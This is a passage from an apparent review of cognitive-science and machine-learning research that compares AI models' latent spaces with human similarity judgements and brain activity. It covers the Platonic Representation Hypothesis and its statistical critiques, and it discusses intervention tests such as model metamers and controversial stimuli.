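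These rankings are less certain than the significance tests imply. In the sentence condition, all the models scored 0.10 or less, and the differences between them were at most a few hundredths. If the 180 words were the observations, two independent correlations would have to differ by about 0.2 to be significant. For smaller differences to come out as significant, the tests must have counted all 16,110 word pairs as observations, which exaggerates the evidence because the pairs aren't independent. Repeating the analysis on random subsets of the words would show which rankings are stable.

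### Spaces built from a model's answers

Researchers can also build a space from a model's similarity judgments, even when the company that owns the model doesn't release its vectors. For *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected about 4.7 million odd-one-out answers each from GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, using the 1,854 THINGS objects. GPT-3.5 received the objects' names and definitions, while Gemini received the photographs. They then applied the method that Zheng and colleagues had developed for human choices.

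Du and colleagues kept the top 66 dimensions from each model to match the number for people, so the content of the dimensions is better evidence of similarity than their number. GPT-3.5 had 31 dimensions that correlated with a human dimension at more than 0.4, and Gemini had 42. All three spaces had dimensions for animals, food and vehicles. The models lacked the human dimensions for white, red, black and tubular things, but had narrower categories, such as frozen treats or headwear.

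The different inputs may explain part of the gap between the two models. People and Gemini could see that the apple in a photograph was red, but the definition given to the language model might not mention that colour. Du and colleagues found that more detailed descriptions of the photographs made a language model's choices more like people's.

These 132 dimensions were derived from answers and aren't axes of a model's latent space. An answer depends on the model's vectors, the instructions, how the model compares the objects and how it turns the result into words. The choice may depend on a few directions in the latent space, while cosine similarity combines all of them. A space built from answers is therefore evidence that the model can produce humanlike judgements, but it doesn't show that the model's vectors for similar objects are close together.

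Du and colleagues measured the difference in two smaller models whose vectors are public. For 48 objects, they calculated one set of similarities from each model's answers and another from its vectors.

| Model | Answers compared with people | Vectors compared with people | Answers compared with vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2-VL (7 billion parameters) | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

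A correlation of 0.55 means that the vectors account linearly for about 30% of the variance in the answers, and 0.38 means about 14%. Llama's answers and vectors match people about equally well, even though they differ considerably from each other. Qwen2-VL's answers match people much better than its vectors do. But its vectors came from the image branch, before the language part of the model had processed them, so this comparison may understate how humanlike its later layers are.

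The same mismatch affects comparisons with CLIP. CLIP can't answer questions, so Du and colleagues generated its odd-one-out choices from the cosine distances between its vectors. In four people who had viewed natural scenes, Gemini's dimensions matched activity in brain areas selective for faces, bodies and places better than CLIP's did. Because Gemini's dimensions were derived from its answers and CLIP's from its vectors, this result can't show which latent space is closer to the brain.

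The result of a comparison can also depend on the task. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) built a three-dimensional space from GPT-3's odd-one-out answers. Distances in this space explained 80% of the variance in distances derived from people's odd-one-out answers, and 82% in distances derived from lists of properties that people had written. But the structures derived from GPT-3's answers on different tasks agreed with one another less well than the human ones did. If each task gives a different space, none of them can simply be treated as the model's latent space.

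Researchers have also applied the method to emotion. *Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (2025) collected millions of odd-one-out judgements of emotional videos from AI models and reports that a multimodal model's space fits the brain's arrangement of emotions better than people's self-reports do. This result is useful for predicting brain activity, but it is weak evidence about the model's internal states, since a model can judge which video would frighten people without having any internal state that resembles fear.

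### When a model's judgements beat human ones

A space built from a model's similarity ratings can predict human behaviour better than one built from human ratings. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, had vision-language models rate the similarity of every pair of 360 photographs of rocks (64,620 pairs). They converted each model's ratings into an eight-dimensional space and did the same with human ratings. For a CLIP-style encoder and ResNet-50, an image classifier, they used the distances between the photographs' vectors instead of ratings.

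They then used each space to predict how other people had sorted 120 of the rocks into ten categories. Their formula assumes that people compare a new rock with the examples they remember. The similarity of rocks i and j is

sᵢⱼ = exp(−c dᵢⱼ),

where dᵢⱼ is their distance in the space and c determines how fast similarity falls with distance. The predicted probability of a category depends on the rock's total similarity to that category's examples, as a share of its similarity to all examples. Suppose c = 1, and a rock lies at a distance of 1 from the only granite example and 2 from the only basalt example. The similarities are 0.37 and 0.14, so the formula predicts that people will choose granite 73% of the time. Two further parameters control how decisive people are and how often they guess. An extended version adds five rated properties of the rocks and lets each dimension have its own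 weight.

| Source of the space | Variance explained, basic version | Variance explained, extended version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's ratings | 89.5% | 92.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout's ratings | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| Human ratings | 83.5% | 92.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL's ratings | 75.7% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 3's ratings | 74.4% | 89.4% |
| CLIP-style encoder's vectors | 72.9% | 89.0% |
| ResNet-50's vectors | 55.0% | 84.0% |

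Sanders and colleagues suggest that the best models provide a less noisy version of human perception. Most pairs of rocks had only one or two human ratings, so the human space was a rough measurement. GPT-4o did better than this rough measurement, but that doesn't show that it understands rocks better than people do. Its lead nearly disappears in the extended version, where human ratings do slightly better than Llama 4's. Collecting more human ratings for each pair would show whether any lead remains.

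A model's judgments can be consistent without being close to people's. In *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, GPT-4o's judgments of materials were more consistent than people's, but its odd-one-out choices matched theirs only 47% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

The rock experiment also doesn't show whether CLIP's latent space is worse than GPT-4o's, because GPT-4o received both photographs at once and could compare them directly, whereas the CLIP-style encoder processed each separately. Sanders and colleagues think this may explain the encoder's lower score. The encoder's vectors matched people well on lightness (0.86) and grain size (0.84) but hardly at all on the difference between red and green (0.09). GPT-4o's space was also weak on red and green (0.32), but its score rose to 0.80 when the team allowed ten dimensions instead of eight. Some of a model's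 apparent insensitivity to colour can therefore come from compressing its answers into too few dimensions. Llama 4, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 all have public weights, so researchers could repeat the test with these models' internal vectors.

People may also train future models directly on the human dimensions. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) uses the 66 human dimensions to make multimodal models more humanlike. If such a model does well on odd-one-out choices, its success is not evidence that ordinary training leads to human dimensions.

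### What text leaves out

Text contains a surprising amount of information about perception. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked GPT models to judge the similarity of stimuli from six perceptual datasets. The models' judgements correlated significantly with human judgements in all six, and reproduced the colour wheel and the spiral arrangement of musical pitch.

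Language models match human word ratings less closely on sensation than on other properties, and least closely on movement. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared human ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. Seven of the rated dimensions, including valence, arousal and size, did not directly concern the senses or movement. Six concerned perception, such as touch and smell, and five concerned actions with body parts, such as the foot or torso.

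The team compared each model's agreement with individual people to the agreement between pairs of people. The four models showed no significant shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons on the seven general dimensions, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on actions. GPT-4 produced all six of those results on the senses and actions. The weaker results there could arise because people seldom write about how they use their torso, or because knowledge of movement depends on having a body. Both explanations predict the same result for a model trained on ordinary text.

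GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on images as well as text, improved most over GPT-3.5 and PaLM on dimensions that people associate with vision. The strength of that association explained 70% of the variation in improvement between the two GPT models and 26% between the two Google models. However, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ in more than their access to images, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they know too little about the training to isolate the effect of images. Bavaresco and Fernández compared better-matched models and found the opposite, but they tested the models' vectors, whereas Xu and colleagues tested ratings that the models gave as answers.

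A similar visual gap appears in the vectors of a language model. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* compared vectors from Llama 3 70B with people's odd-one-out choices about the THINGS photographs. The vectors predicted the choices less well than the noise ceiling allows, and they diverged from human judgements on dimensions that depend on appearance. Llama had the same disadvantage as GPT-3.5, because it received only text and not the photographs.

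### Visual bias in image networks

Image networks tend to err in the other direction. The image classifier VGG-16, for example, has more dimensions that concern how an object looks than people do. Mahner and colleagues based this finding on the judgement of two experts, but a comparison with a text model's vectors gave a similar result, so the experts' preferences don't explain it. The bias also appeared in four other networks and was stronger in VGG-16's earlier layers.

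A model dimension can pass a convincing test of its label and still differ from the corresponding human dimension. Mahner and colleagues used an image generator, StyleGAN-XL, to create pictures that would score as high as possible on a chosen dimension of VGG-16. The pictures usually fitted the label people had given the dimension. But the highest-scoring pictures reveal little about objects in the middle of the scale, or about objects that score highly for an unexpected reason. A direct comparison with the human dimensions revealed differences in how such objects scored.

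Automatic labels don't yet solve this problem. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), people rated 1,059 dimensions from vision models by looking at sets of pictures, and three multimodal language models described the same pictures. Labels based on these descriptions agreed with the majority of people for only 52% of the dimensions. For some sets of pictures, the language models found no common theme.

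CLIP's training might correct the visual bias, since captions usually say what things are. But networks such as VGG-16 learned from labels that also name objects, so language can't be the whole explanation.

### Training data and objective

Architecture seems to affect a model's agreement with people less than its training data and objective do. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) tested a wide range of image models on the THINGS choices without any fitting. Agreement with people differed substantially among ResNet-50 networks trained with different objectives, but networks with different architectures and the same objective agreed with people about equally well. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, hardly predicted agreement with people (r = 0.10), and larger networks weren't consistently more humanlike.

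CLIP, ALIGN and a related encoder, BASIC, did substantially better than networks trained on ImageNet, but so did networks trained to classify larger and more varied sets of images. CLIP's advantage over ordinary classifiers may therefore come from more varied images and not from language. After fitting, CLIP also tends to win odd-one-out comparisons even when another model generated the answers, which is another reason to be cautious about its rank.

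Muttenthaler and colleagues found gaps in all the models, which represented food and animals well but did poorly on the human dimensions for sports and royalty. A linear map fitted to THINGS choices improved the match on new images and on two other sets of similarity judgements. The vectors evidently contained much of the relevant information but weighted it differently from people.

To isolate the effect of language, researchers can train the same kind of network on different targets. Simkova and colleagues compared recurrent image networks trained to predict object categories with others trained to predict a language model's vector for the image's caption. People's similarity judgements matched the caption-trained networks better than the category-trained ones. Their judgements of photographs matched the caption-trained networks better than the caption vectors alone, while their judgements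 of captions matched both equally well. So an image network can benefit from a language-based target and still keep visual detail that the caption leaves out. But captions also describe actions and relations, which a list of categories omits, so the benefit might come from a richer description and not from language as such.

The idea builds on Doerig and colleagues' *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, which found that a language model's caption vectors predict the brain's responses to scenes. Simkova and colleagues take such results as a sign that language models may capture a code that vision and language share. But the language model in these studies works from captions by people who looked at the photographs and described what seemed important, so its input already contains the results of human vision. The match shows that a scene's meaning, as people describe it, is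 related to activity in the visual cortex, but not that a language model would pick out the same things from a photograph.

The source of the images can also favour one latent space. In *Brain2GAN* (2024), Dado and colleagues found that one of the latent spaces of StyleGAN, an image generator, predicted a macaque's visual cortex activity in response to faces and natural images better than CLIP's did. But StyleGAN had generated the images, so its codes described them exactly, while CLIP's had to be inferred from the pixels. Testing both models on real photographs would be fairer.

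### How old the models are

Most of this evidence concerns old models. BERT is from 2018, VisualBERT and LXMERT from 2019, CLIP from 2021, GPT-3.5 from 2022 and Gemini 1.0 from 2023. Llama 4, whose similarity ratings Sanders and colleagues tested, is from 2025. The three language models that described the dimensions of vision models are newer, but that test compared their descriptions with people's labels, so it provides no evidence about their latent spaces. The study by Bavaresco and colleagues is the closest to a 2026 replication, but its newest models are from 2024.

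Newer models won't necessarily match people better. In that study, VisualBERT and LXMERT usually matched people better than IDEFICS2 and LLaVA-NeXT, which are newer and much more capable. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that training a model to generate text may make its vectors for individual words less informative. The fair comparison still hasn't been done for current models, but it wouldn't require new human data. Researchers could give a recent multimodal model with public weights the THINGS photographs, collect its odd-one-out answers, and compare both the answers and the vectors from each layer with the existing human choices.

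## What agreement between models shows about people

Separately trained models often arrange the same items in similar ways, even when one learned only from pictures and another only from text. Some researchers see this as indirect evidence about the mind. If models with different architectures and training data arrive at the same latent space, that space may reflect the world. Human minds developed in the same world, so they probably share the space too.

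The argument needs three premises: models converge, the structure of the world makes them converge, and that structure has also shaped human minds. Comparing models can test the first premise, but it can't show that people have the same latent space.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the best-known version of the argument, proposes that neural networks with different objectives, data and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name compares the pictures and texts in the training data to the shadows in Plato's allegory of the cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

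The paper first compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more visual tasks were more similar to one another. It then gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and their captions to language models, and counted how many nearest neighbours each image shared with its caption. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models. But the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and the paper leaves open whether the rest is noise or a real difference.

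"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why models converge. Fewer arrangements suit many tasks than suit a few, larger models are more likely to find the best arrangement, and training favours simple solutions.

The paper also gives a proof for an idealised world made up of separate events. Some models learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together in time. With enough data, the dot product of two vectors in such a model becomes

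f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability of observing a and b together. Suppose thunder and lightning each make up 10% of events. If events were independent, 1% of neighbouring pairs would consist of thunder and then lightning. If the real figure is 5%, the logarithm is log 5, or 1.6.

If every event had exactly one picture and exactly one description, the pictures would occur together with the same probabilities as the descriptions. Both kinds of model would then learn the same dot products, and their spaces would differ only by a rotation. Real captions break this assumption, because pictures of a red umbrella and a blue one may both be captioned "an umbrella". The paper acknowledges this and reports that more detailed captions made the two kinds of model more similar.

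### Correcting for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, February 2026) showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance. Wider layers raise the CKA score even when the vectors are unrelated. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the highest-scoring pair. A 12-layer model and a 24-layer model have 288 pairs, while two models twice as deep have 1,152.

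Their correction, permutation calibration, measures how high the score would be if the images and captions had nothing to do with each other:

1. Calculate the score for every pair of layers, with each image matched to its own caption, and take the highest, T.
2. Shuffle the captions, using the same shuffle for every layer. Recalculate all the scores and again take the highest. Repeat this K times.
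3. Sort T and the K shuffled scores from lowest to highest. The threshold c is the score in position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up. With 200 shuffles and α = 0.05, it is the 191st of 201.
4. Calculate the calibrated score,

T_cal = max[(T − c) / (T_max − c), 0],

where T_max is the highest possible score, usually 1.

The shuffles also give a p-value, which is (1 + the number of shuffled scores at least as high as T) / (K + 1).

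Suppose two small models have a similarity score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.10, and two large models have a score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.35. The calibrated scores are 0.33 and 0.23, so the large models no longer appear more similar to each other than the small ones do.

Gröger and colleagues applied this method to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration lowered the correlation between the CKA score and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for Procrustes distance fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while the one for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. The chance level for neighbours is about 1% here regardless of the models' size, so there was little to correct.

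According to the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, models converge on which items are near one another, but little evidence remains for global convergence.

### Which items are related and how far apart they are

You et al. replied in September 2026 that this comparison changed two things at once. The neighbour score is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA covers the whole set of items and depends on how similar the items are. Either change might have made the trend disappear.

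To separate them, the team devised a score that covers the whole set but ignores distances. It uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. A tree for n items has n − 1 links, so if L_X and L_Y are the links in two models' trees, the overlap is

S = |L_X ∩ L_Y| / (n − 1).

After calibration, this overlap generally rose with model size, as the neighbour score did. Across the 204 pairs of models, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968.

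The team then added its distance weighting to both scores, with a smaller τ demanding closer agreement.

| Strictness | Weight of a link whose length differs by 10% | Neighbour score remaining | Spanning-tree score remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances ignored | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| τ = 1 | 91% | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| τ = 0.1 | 39% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| τ = 0.01 | Below 0.01% | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter rule can only lower the weights, so some drop is inevitable. The rise with model size also weakened, both locally and across the whole set, which is more informative than the drop itself. By these measures, models converge much more on which items are related than on how far apart they are.

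However, the evidence for the whole set is weaker than it looks. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, since otherwise swapping that link in would shorten the tree. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that these nearest-neighbour links make up about 88% of the links that vision and language models share. The other links overlapped more than expected by chance in nearly all pairs of models, but no trend with model size was established.

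Shi and colleagues also found a problem with the calibration. The layers with the highest chance score set the threshold, even if the real match is in other layers. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When the team chose the layer in advance, calibration didn't reverse the trend in any of four families.

This leaves global convergence unresolved. The comparison includes only three sizes of LLaMA-1, and a seemingly minor choice can reverse the result. For the BLOOMZ models, normalising the vectors differently changed the CKA trend from 0.70 to −1.00 and the neighbour trend from 0.84 to −0.92.

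### How coarse the agreement is

An image's ten nearest neighbours in a set of 1,024 are the closest 1%, but they may not be very close to it. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the set to 15 million images and captions. The share of neighbours that a vision model and a language model had in common fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. In the larger set, two vision models or two language models still shared between 35% and 62% of their neighbours.

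With more items to choose from, each model finds closer neighbours, but the models differ in which similarities count. The vision model might pick a car photographed in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption naming the same make. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% at every size, the score stayed stable. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to this change of scale. The two findings are compatible, since both imply that the similarity is clearest for broad groups.

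Missing detail in the captions can't explain the whole difference. Longer captions helped up to about 100 to 250 words, but even with 500-word captions, the RSA scores between vision and language models were only 51% to 58% of those between vision models. The rise with capability also levelled off for recent language models when the team measured capability with tests of reasoning and knowledge.

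These results best support grouping out of the five grades of correspondence, and only for fairly broad groups. Distances are also somewhat similar across models, but there is only weak evidence that they become more similar as models improve. None of these scores tests whether models share dimensions or use them in the same way. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proves a result about distances in an idealized world, but its main evidence comes from comparing neighbours in real models.

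### Why models are not independent witnesses

Even complete convergence between models wouldn't show that the world caused it. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found a higher average similarity (CKA) between untrained language models (0.864) than between trained ones (0.612). Untrained models have learned nothing about the world, so their similarity must come from their architecture and inputs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, but reports no consensus on what the models are converging to.

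People are another possible cause of this agreement, since they write the text, choose what to photograph, and decide what to mention in a caption. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) accept that models share a structure but reject the idea that it must reflect fundamental reality. Their example is the word for "dragon", which lies near the words for "serpent" and "monster" in both English and Portuguese. Dragons don't exist, so this similarity comes from what people say about them, not from observing them.

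A simple calculation shows why adding more models doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the distances in each model are the sum of three independent parts, one from the world, one from human habits of description, and one peculiar to the model. If their variances are W, H and E, the distances in two models correlate at

(W + H) / (W + H + E).

The correlation is 0.6 whether W = 0.6 and H = 0 or W = 0 and H = 0.6, with E = 0.4 in both cases. A hundred models trained on the same kind of data would give the same result. Human judgements may contain the same habits of description, so comparing models with people can't separate W from H either.

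Even if models resemble one another because they all learned from what people write, their latent spaces could still correspond to human cognitive states, because learning from that writing could produce a real correspondence. But in that case, the similarity between models adds little to the evidence from comparing one model with people directly, and there is no reason to expect a match for states that people rarely express.

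*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts that if brains share the space on which models converge, whatever brings models closer together should also bring them closer to brains. The evidence is mixed. Language models that predict words better often predict brain activity better, but larger image networks aren't consistently more humanlike.

### Evidence from languages and preferences

Defenders of a shared space can point to studies that include people. Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, used the same fMRI recordings as Yang and colleagues, of people hearing *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. They also used half of the story's sentences to fit rotations between each pair of three BERT models, each trained on only one of these languages. On the other half, the correlation between rotated vectors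 was 0.115 higher than for untrained models, averaged over all layers, and the difference peaked at 0.154 in the later middle layers.

Encoding models fitted to listeners of one language also predicted responses across much of the brain in listeners of the other languages. Every test used a part of the story left out of the fitting. The regions that were easy to predict within a language were also easy to predict across languages (r = 0.974).

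The transfer is good evidence that people's brains respond similarly to the same story in different languages. It is weaker evidence that models and brains share a space, because each prediction uses only one language's model. If English and Mandarin listeners respond alike, anything that predicts one group's responses should also predict the other's. This includes sentence length, since a long sentence usually stays long in translation.

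A common cause could also explain the agreement. The story is a children's book, and its translators tried to preserve the meaning. Zada and colleagues suggest that speakers of different languages form similar concepts because they live in similar environments and have similar needs. The models could have learned these concepts from text.

*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (He, Trott and Khosla, 2025) tested whether vision and language models represent images and text more similarly when people prefer the image. It used 1,000 prompts, each with two pictures from an image generator, one of which a person had chosen as better. In all eight pairs of models, a linear map between the two models' vectors predicted held-out items better for the preferred pictures than for the rejected ones.

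The match also depended on content. Turning photographs grey or rotating them by 15 degrees barely lowered the score, but removing objects or backgrounds lowered it more. Averaging the vectors of several captions raised the score, but only if the captions all belonged to the same image.

These checks make it unlikely that the match comes only from superficial features. But people may prefer a picture because it shows what the prompt asked for. If the prompt mentions a dog and one picture has no dog, people will reject that picture, and its vector will also be harder to predict from the text. In that case, the result shows that both models represent the dog, which supports the decoding claim, but not that either represents the viewer's preference. The eight pairs were also tested on the same prompts, so their results aren't independent.

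### What would count as independent evidence

The closest existing test may be a study of colour in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. The study arranged colours by how often they occur together in small photographs, without using any text. This arrangement roughly matched both human colour perception and the arrangement in language models.

The study rules out language as a cause, but not human influence. People chose the photographs, and digital cameras record red, green and blue because human eyes are sensitive to three ranges of light. Kawakita and colleagues found that even plain RGB coordinates match human colour judgements moderately well, so a rough match requires little learning.

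A better test would train a model on recordings that nobody selected for their content, such as months of video and sound from fixed cameras and microphones in forests and on the seabed. The model would learn by predicting missing parts of the recordings, without captions or labels. Researchers would then compare its vectors for animals, plants and weather with people's similarity judgements, and check that the trained model matches those judgements better than the same network did before training.

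People would still have chosen the architecture and the sensors. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* acknowledges that researchers often aim for humanlike systems, which could itself produce convergence. The test should therefore include several architectures and some sensors unlike human senses, such as sonar. It should also include a control model trained on the same amount of data, in the form of captioned photographs. If the control matched people much better, a likely reason would be that people had selected and described its data. If the two matched people about equally well, the case that the world is the common cause would be much stronger.

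## Testing the mapping by intervention

A latent space can match human data only because two properties occur together in the stimuli. In an intervention, researchers change one property, hold correlated properties fixed, and check whether the human response changes as the mapping predicts.

For example, one model might represent how threatening a picture is and another how dark it is. If the two properties correlate at 0.9 in a set of pictures, and people's fear depends only on threat, the first model's values correlate with fear at 1 and the second's at 0.9, a difference that noise can easily hide. But if new pictures are two standard deviations more threatening and no darker, the first model predicts that fear will rise by two standard deviations and the second predicts no change. Even a small experiment can distinguish these predictions.

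The change has to affect only the property being tested. A direction that makes a face happier may also reveal more teeth, and people might respond to the teeth. Changing a picture also shows only how the picture affects people, so a claim about causal role needs evidence about what happens inside them as well.

### Generating pictures from a latent space

Lauri Kangassalo and colleagues at the University of Helsinki used brain activity to search the latent space of a GAN for faces. Team member Michiel Spapé describes the method in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Computers Generate Faces Based on Mental Maps* (2020). Participants kept a target in mind, such as a smiling face, while they looked at artificial faces. The team recorded the electrical activity at their scalps (EEG), and a classifier used the response to each face to estimate whether that face matched the target. Each face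 is a point in the latent space, so the team could combine the points for the faces classified as matches and generate a new face from the result. The participants didn't see the generated faces until months later. In blind evaluations, these faces matched the intended category almost every time.

Faces that fit a target evidently lie close enough together that combining them gives another face that fits, which supports a grouping claim about the GAN. But the brain signal only separates relevant faces from irrelevant ones, so participants could have supplied the same information by pressing a button. The rest of the generated face comes from the GAN. Spapé describes the method as "more like interactive modelling than directly decoding". The faces generated for "old", for example, rarely looked female, but because the GAN was trained on pictures of celebrities, the team couldn't tell whether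 this bias came from the GAN or from the participants.

In a follow-up, participants concentrated on faces they found attractive and later judged the face generated for them. This is a better test of an individual's mind, because only the participant knows the right answer. It needs a control in which people also judge faces generated from other participants' brain activity. The faces generated for men were very similar, so a man might like a face generated for another man as much as the one generated for him.

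Wei, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *CoCoG*, generate pictures of objects that vary along named concepts. They used the odd-one-out choices from THINGS to fit a map from CLIP's image vectors to 42 concept dimensions. This map predicts 64% of the choices. Diffusion models then turn a chosen set of concept values into a CLIP vector, and the vector into a picture. A researcher can therefore make an object more colourful while trying to keep its other concept values fixed.

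Wei and colleagues report that this can manipulate human similarity judgements, but they demonstrate it with a hypothetical task. A participant would see a query picture and decide which of two reference pictures it resembles more. CoCoG measures similarity by dot products, so raising the query's value on concept k by δ changes the difference between the two similarities by

δ(r₁ₖ − r₂ₖ),

where r₁ₖ and r₂ₖ are the values of the two references on that concept. If these are 2 and 0, and the query was equally similar to both, raising its value by 0.5 increases the predicted share of people who choose the first reference from 50% to 73%. This shift follows from the formula, whatever people would actually choose.

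CoCoG also predicts that pictures with the same concept values should lead to similar judgements, even after a text prompt has turned one of them into a picture of a teddy bear. This prediction is riskier because showing such pictures to people could easily prove it wrong.

### Sentences chosen to raise or lower brain activity

A stronger test used sentences and measured the result in new people. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) scanned five people with fMRI while they read 1,000 varied six-word sentences. A ridge regression on vectors from GPT2-XL predicted the average activity of the left-hemisphere language network. On sentences not used to fit the regression, the predictions correlated with the measured activity at 0.38, against a noise ceiling of 0.56.

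The team then used the regression to rank about 1.8 million other sentences. They picked the 250 with the highest predicted activity, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will", and the 250 with the lowest, such as "We were sitting on the couch". Separately, they altered random sentences step by step to push the predicted activity up or down.

| Experiment | New participants | Sentences meant to raise activity | Sentences meant to lower activity |
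|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen sentences in mixed order | 3 | 85.7% above ordinary sentences | 97.5% below |
| Chosen sentences grouped by type | 4 | 12.9% above | 56.6% below |
| Altered sentences | 2 | 57% above | No reduction |

The altered sentences often resembled lists of words, and the regression was fitted on data that contained no such lists. This probably explains why the altered sentences failed to lower activity. The effect had the same direction in the first two experiments, but its size differed a lot between them.

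The sentences and participants were new, so leakage between neighbouring sentences can't explain the result. Sentence length can't explain the original fit either, because all 1,000 sentences had six words.

However, the model predicts only one number per sentence, the amount of activity. Two sentences with unrelated meanings can produce the same amount, so this success supports a decoding claim about how strongly the network responds, not one about distances between thoughts. Tuckute and colleagues found that the response depended mainly on how surprising and well formed a sentence was, so a simple measure of surprise might have picked many of the same sentences. A harder test would use sentences that are equally surprising and well formed but for which the model predicts different activity.

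### Stimuli on which models disagree

Testing two models on random stimuli is an inefficient way to choose between them. If the models make the same prediction for 95% of stimuli, only about 50 of 1,000 random stimuli can provide evidence for one model over the other.

*Controversial stimuli* (2019) describes how to avoid this waste. An algorithm starts from a noise image and changes it gradually until two object-recognition models classify it differently. People then say what they see. They can't agree with both models, so every answer counts against at least one of them, and nobody needs to know the correct label beforehand. An older method, the MAD competition, raises or lowers one model's response while holding the other's fixed, which is the kind of change that separates threat from darkness.

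*Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) applies the idea to pairs of sentences. One model gives the first sentence a higher probability, the other gives the second a higher probability, and people judge which is more probable. The pairs can come from a collection of texts, or an algorithm can make them by modifying natural sentences. They can distinguish models that seem equivalent on ordinary sentences.

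The winning model may still differ greatly from humans, and both methods compare the models' outputs rather than their latent spaces. To compare latent spaces, researchers could follow Avitan and Golan's advice and choose sets of three photographs where the distances in one model's latent space imply a different odd one out than the distances in the other's.

### Stimuli that a model treats as identical

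Researchers can also test a single model by looking for differences that it ignores and people notice. Metamers, as *MAME* defines them, are physically different stimuli that a system processes as equivalent. If a person's answer to a picture x depends only on the information in a model's vector f(x), then

answer = h(f(x))

for some function h. Two pictures with the same vector must then get the same answer. This holds however flexible h is, so a researcher can't rescue the claim by fitting a more complicated map.

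Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They started from noise and adjusted it until its vector at a chosen stage of a network almost matched that of a natural image. All later stages then matched too, so the network gave both images the same label. People saw the new image and chose one of 16 categories for it.

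For all ten object-recognition networks in the main experiments, people recognised fewer metamers from later stages and were near chance at the last ones. Many of these images looked like noise. The result was the same for two speech-recognition networks, tested with sounds, and for four image networks trained without labels. This is direct evidence against a claim about distances, because the model places the noise-like image and the natural image at practically the same point.

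Networks that predict brain activity well can still fail in this way. Three of the first five networks ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark of such predictions. Across 26 visual networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between brain scores and how recognisable the metamers were, after correcting for multiple tests. The measurements for the inferior temporal cortex were reliable enough that a correlation of up to 0.92 could have appeared. Brain benchmarks mostly use stimuli that people can recognise, so a regression can do well on them even if the network ignores information that people need for other stimuli.

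Training networks to resist tiny, misleading changes to their inputs made the metamers easier for people to recognise, though not as easy as natural images. Other networks usually failed to recognise the metamers that people couldn't. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems specific to that network. This also limits the evidence for a shared latent space, since models that respond similarly to natural images can still differ in what they ignore.

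A failure shows that the vectors lack information that people use for the task, but something in the brain could still resemble the vectors. Passing is also weak evidence, because a network that only copied its input would pass.

### Removing a model's match to the brain

L-PACT removes a component of a model and checks whether the model gets worse at predicting brain activity. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (Merlin and Toneva, 2026) does the reverse by removing this ability and checking what else the model loses.

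The researchers further trained versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama on stories that people had read during fMRI. One part of the training preserved the models' ability to predict words. In the other part, an added layer learned to predict the brain activity from the model's vectors, while the rest of the model learned to make that prediction harder. Control models had the same training with the brain images shuffled, so there was no real match to remove.

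Merlin and Toneva then used more than 200 datasets to test how well classifiers could read linguistic properties from the vectors. Overall, the classifiers did better on the control models' vectors significantly more often, although both kinds of model predicted the text about equally well. The result was weaker for GPT-2. It just missed significance with one set of brain data (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent with the other, because the training had removed less of the match. The average differences for separate areas such as syntax and semantics all favoured the control models, but none was significant.

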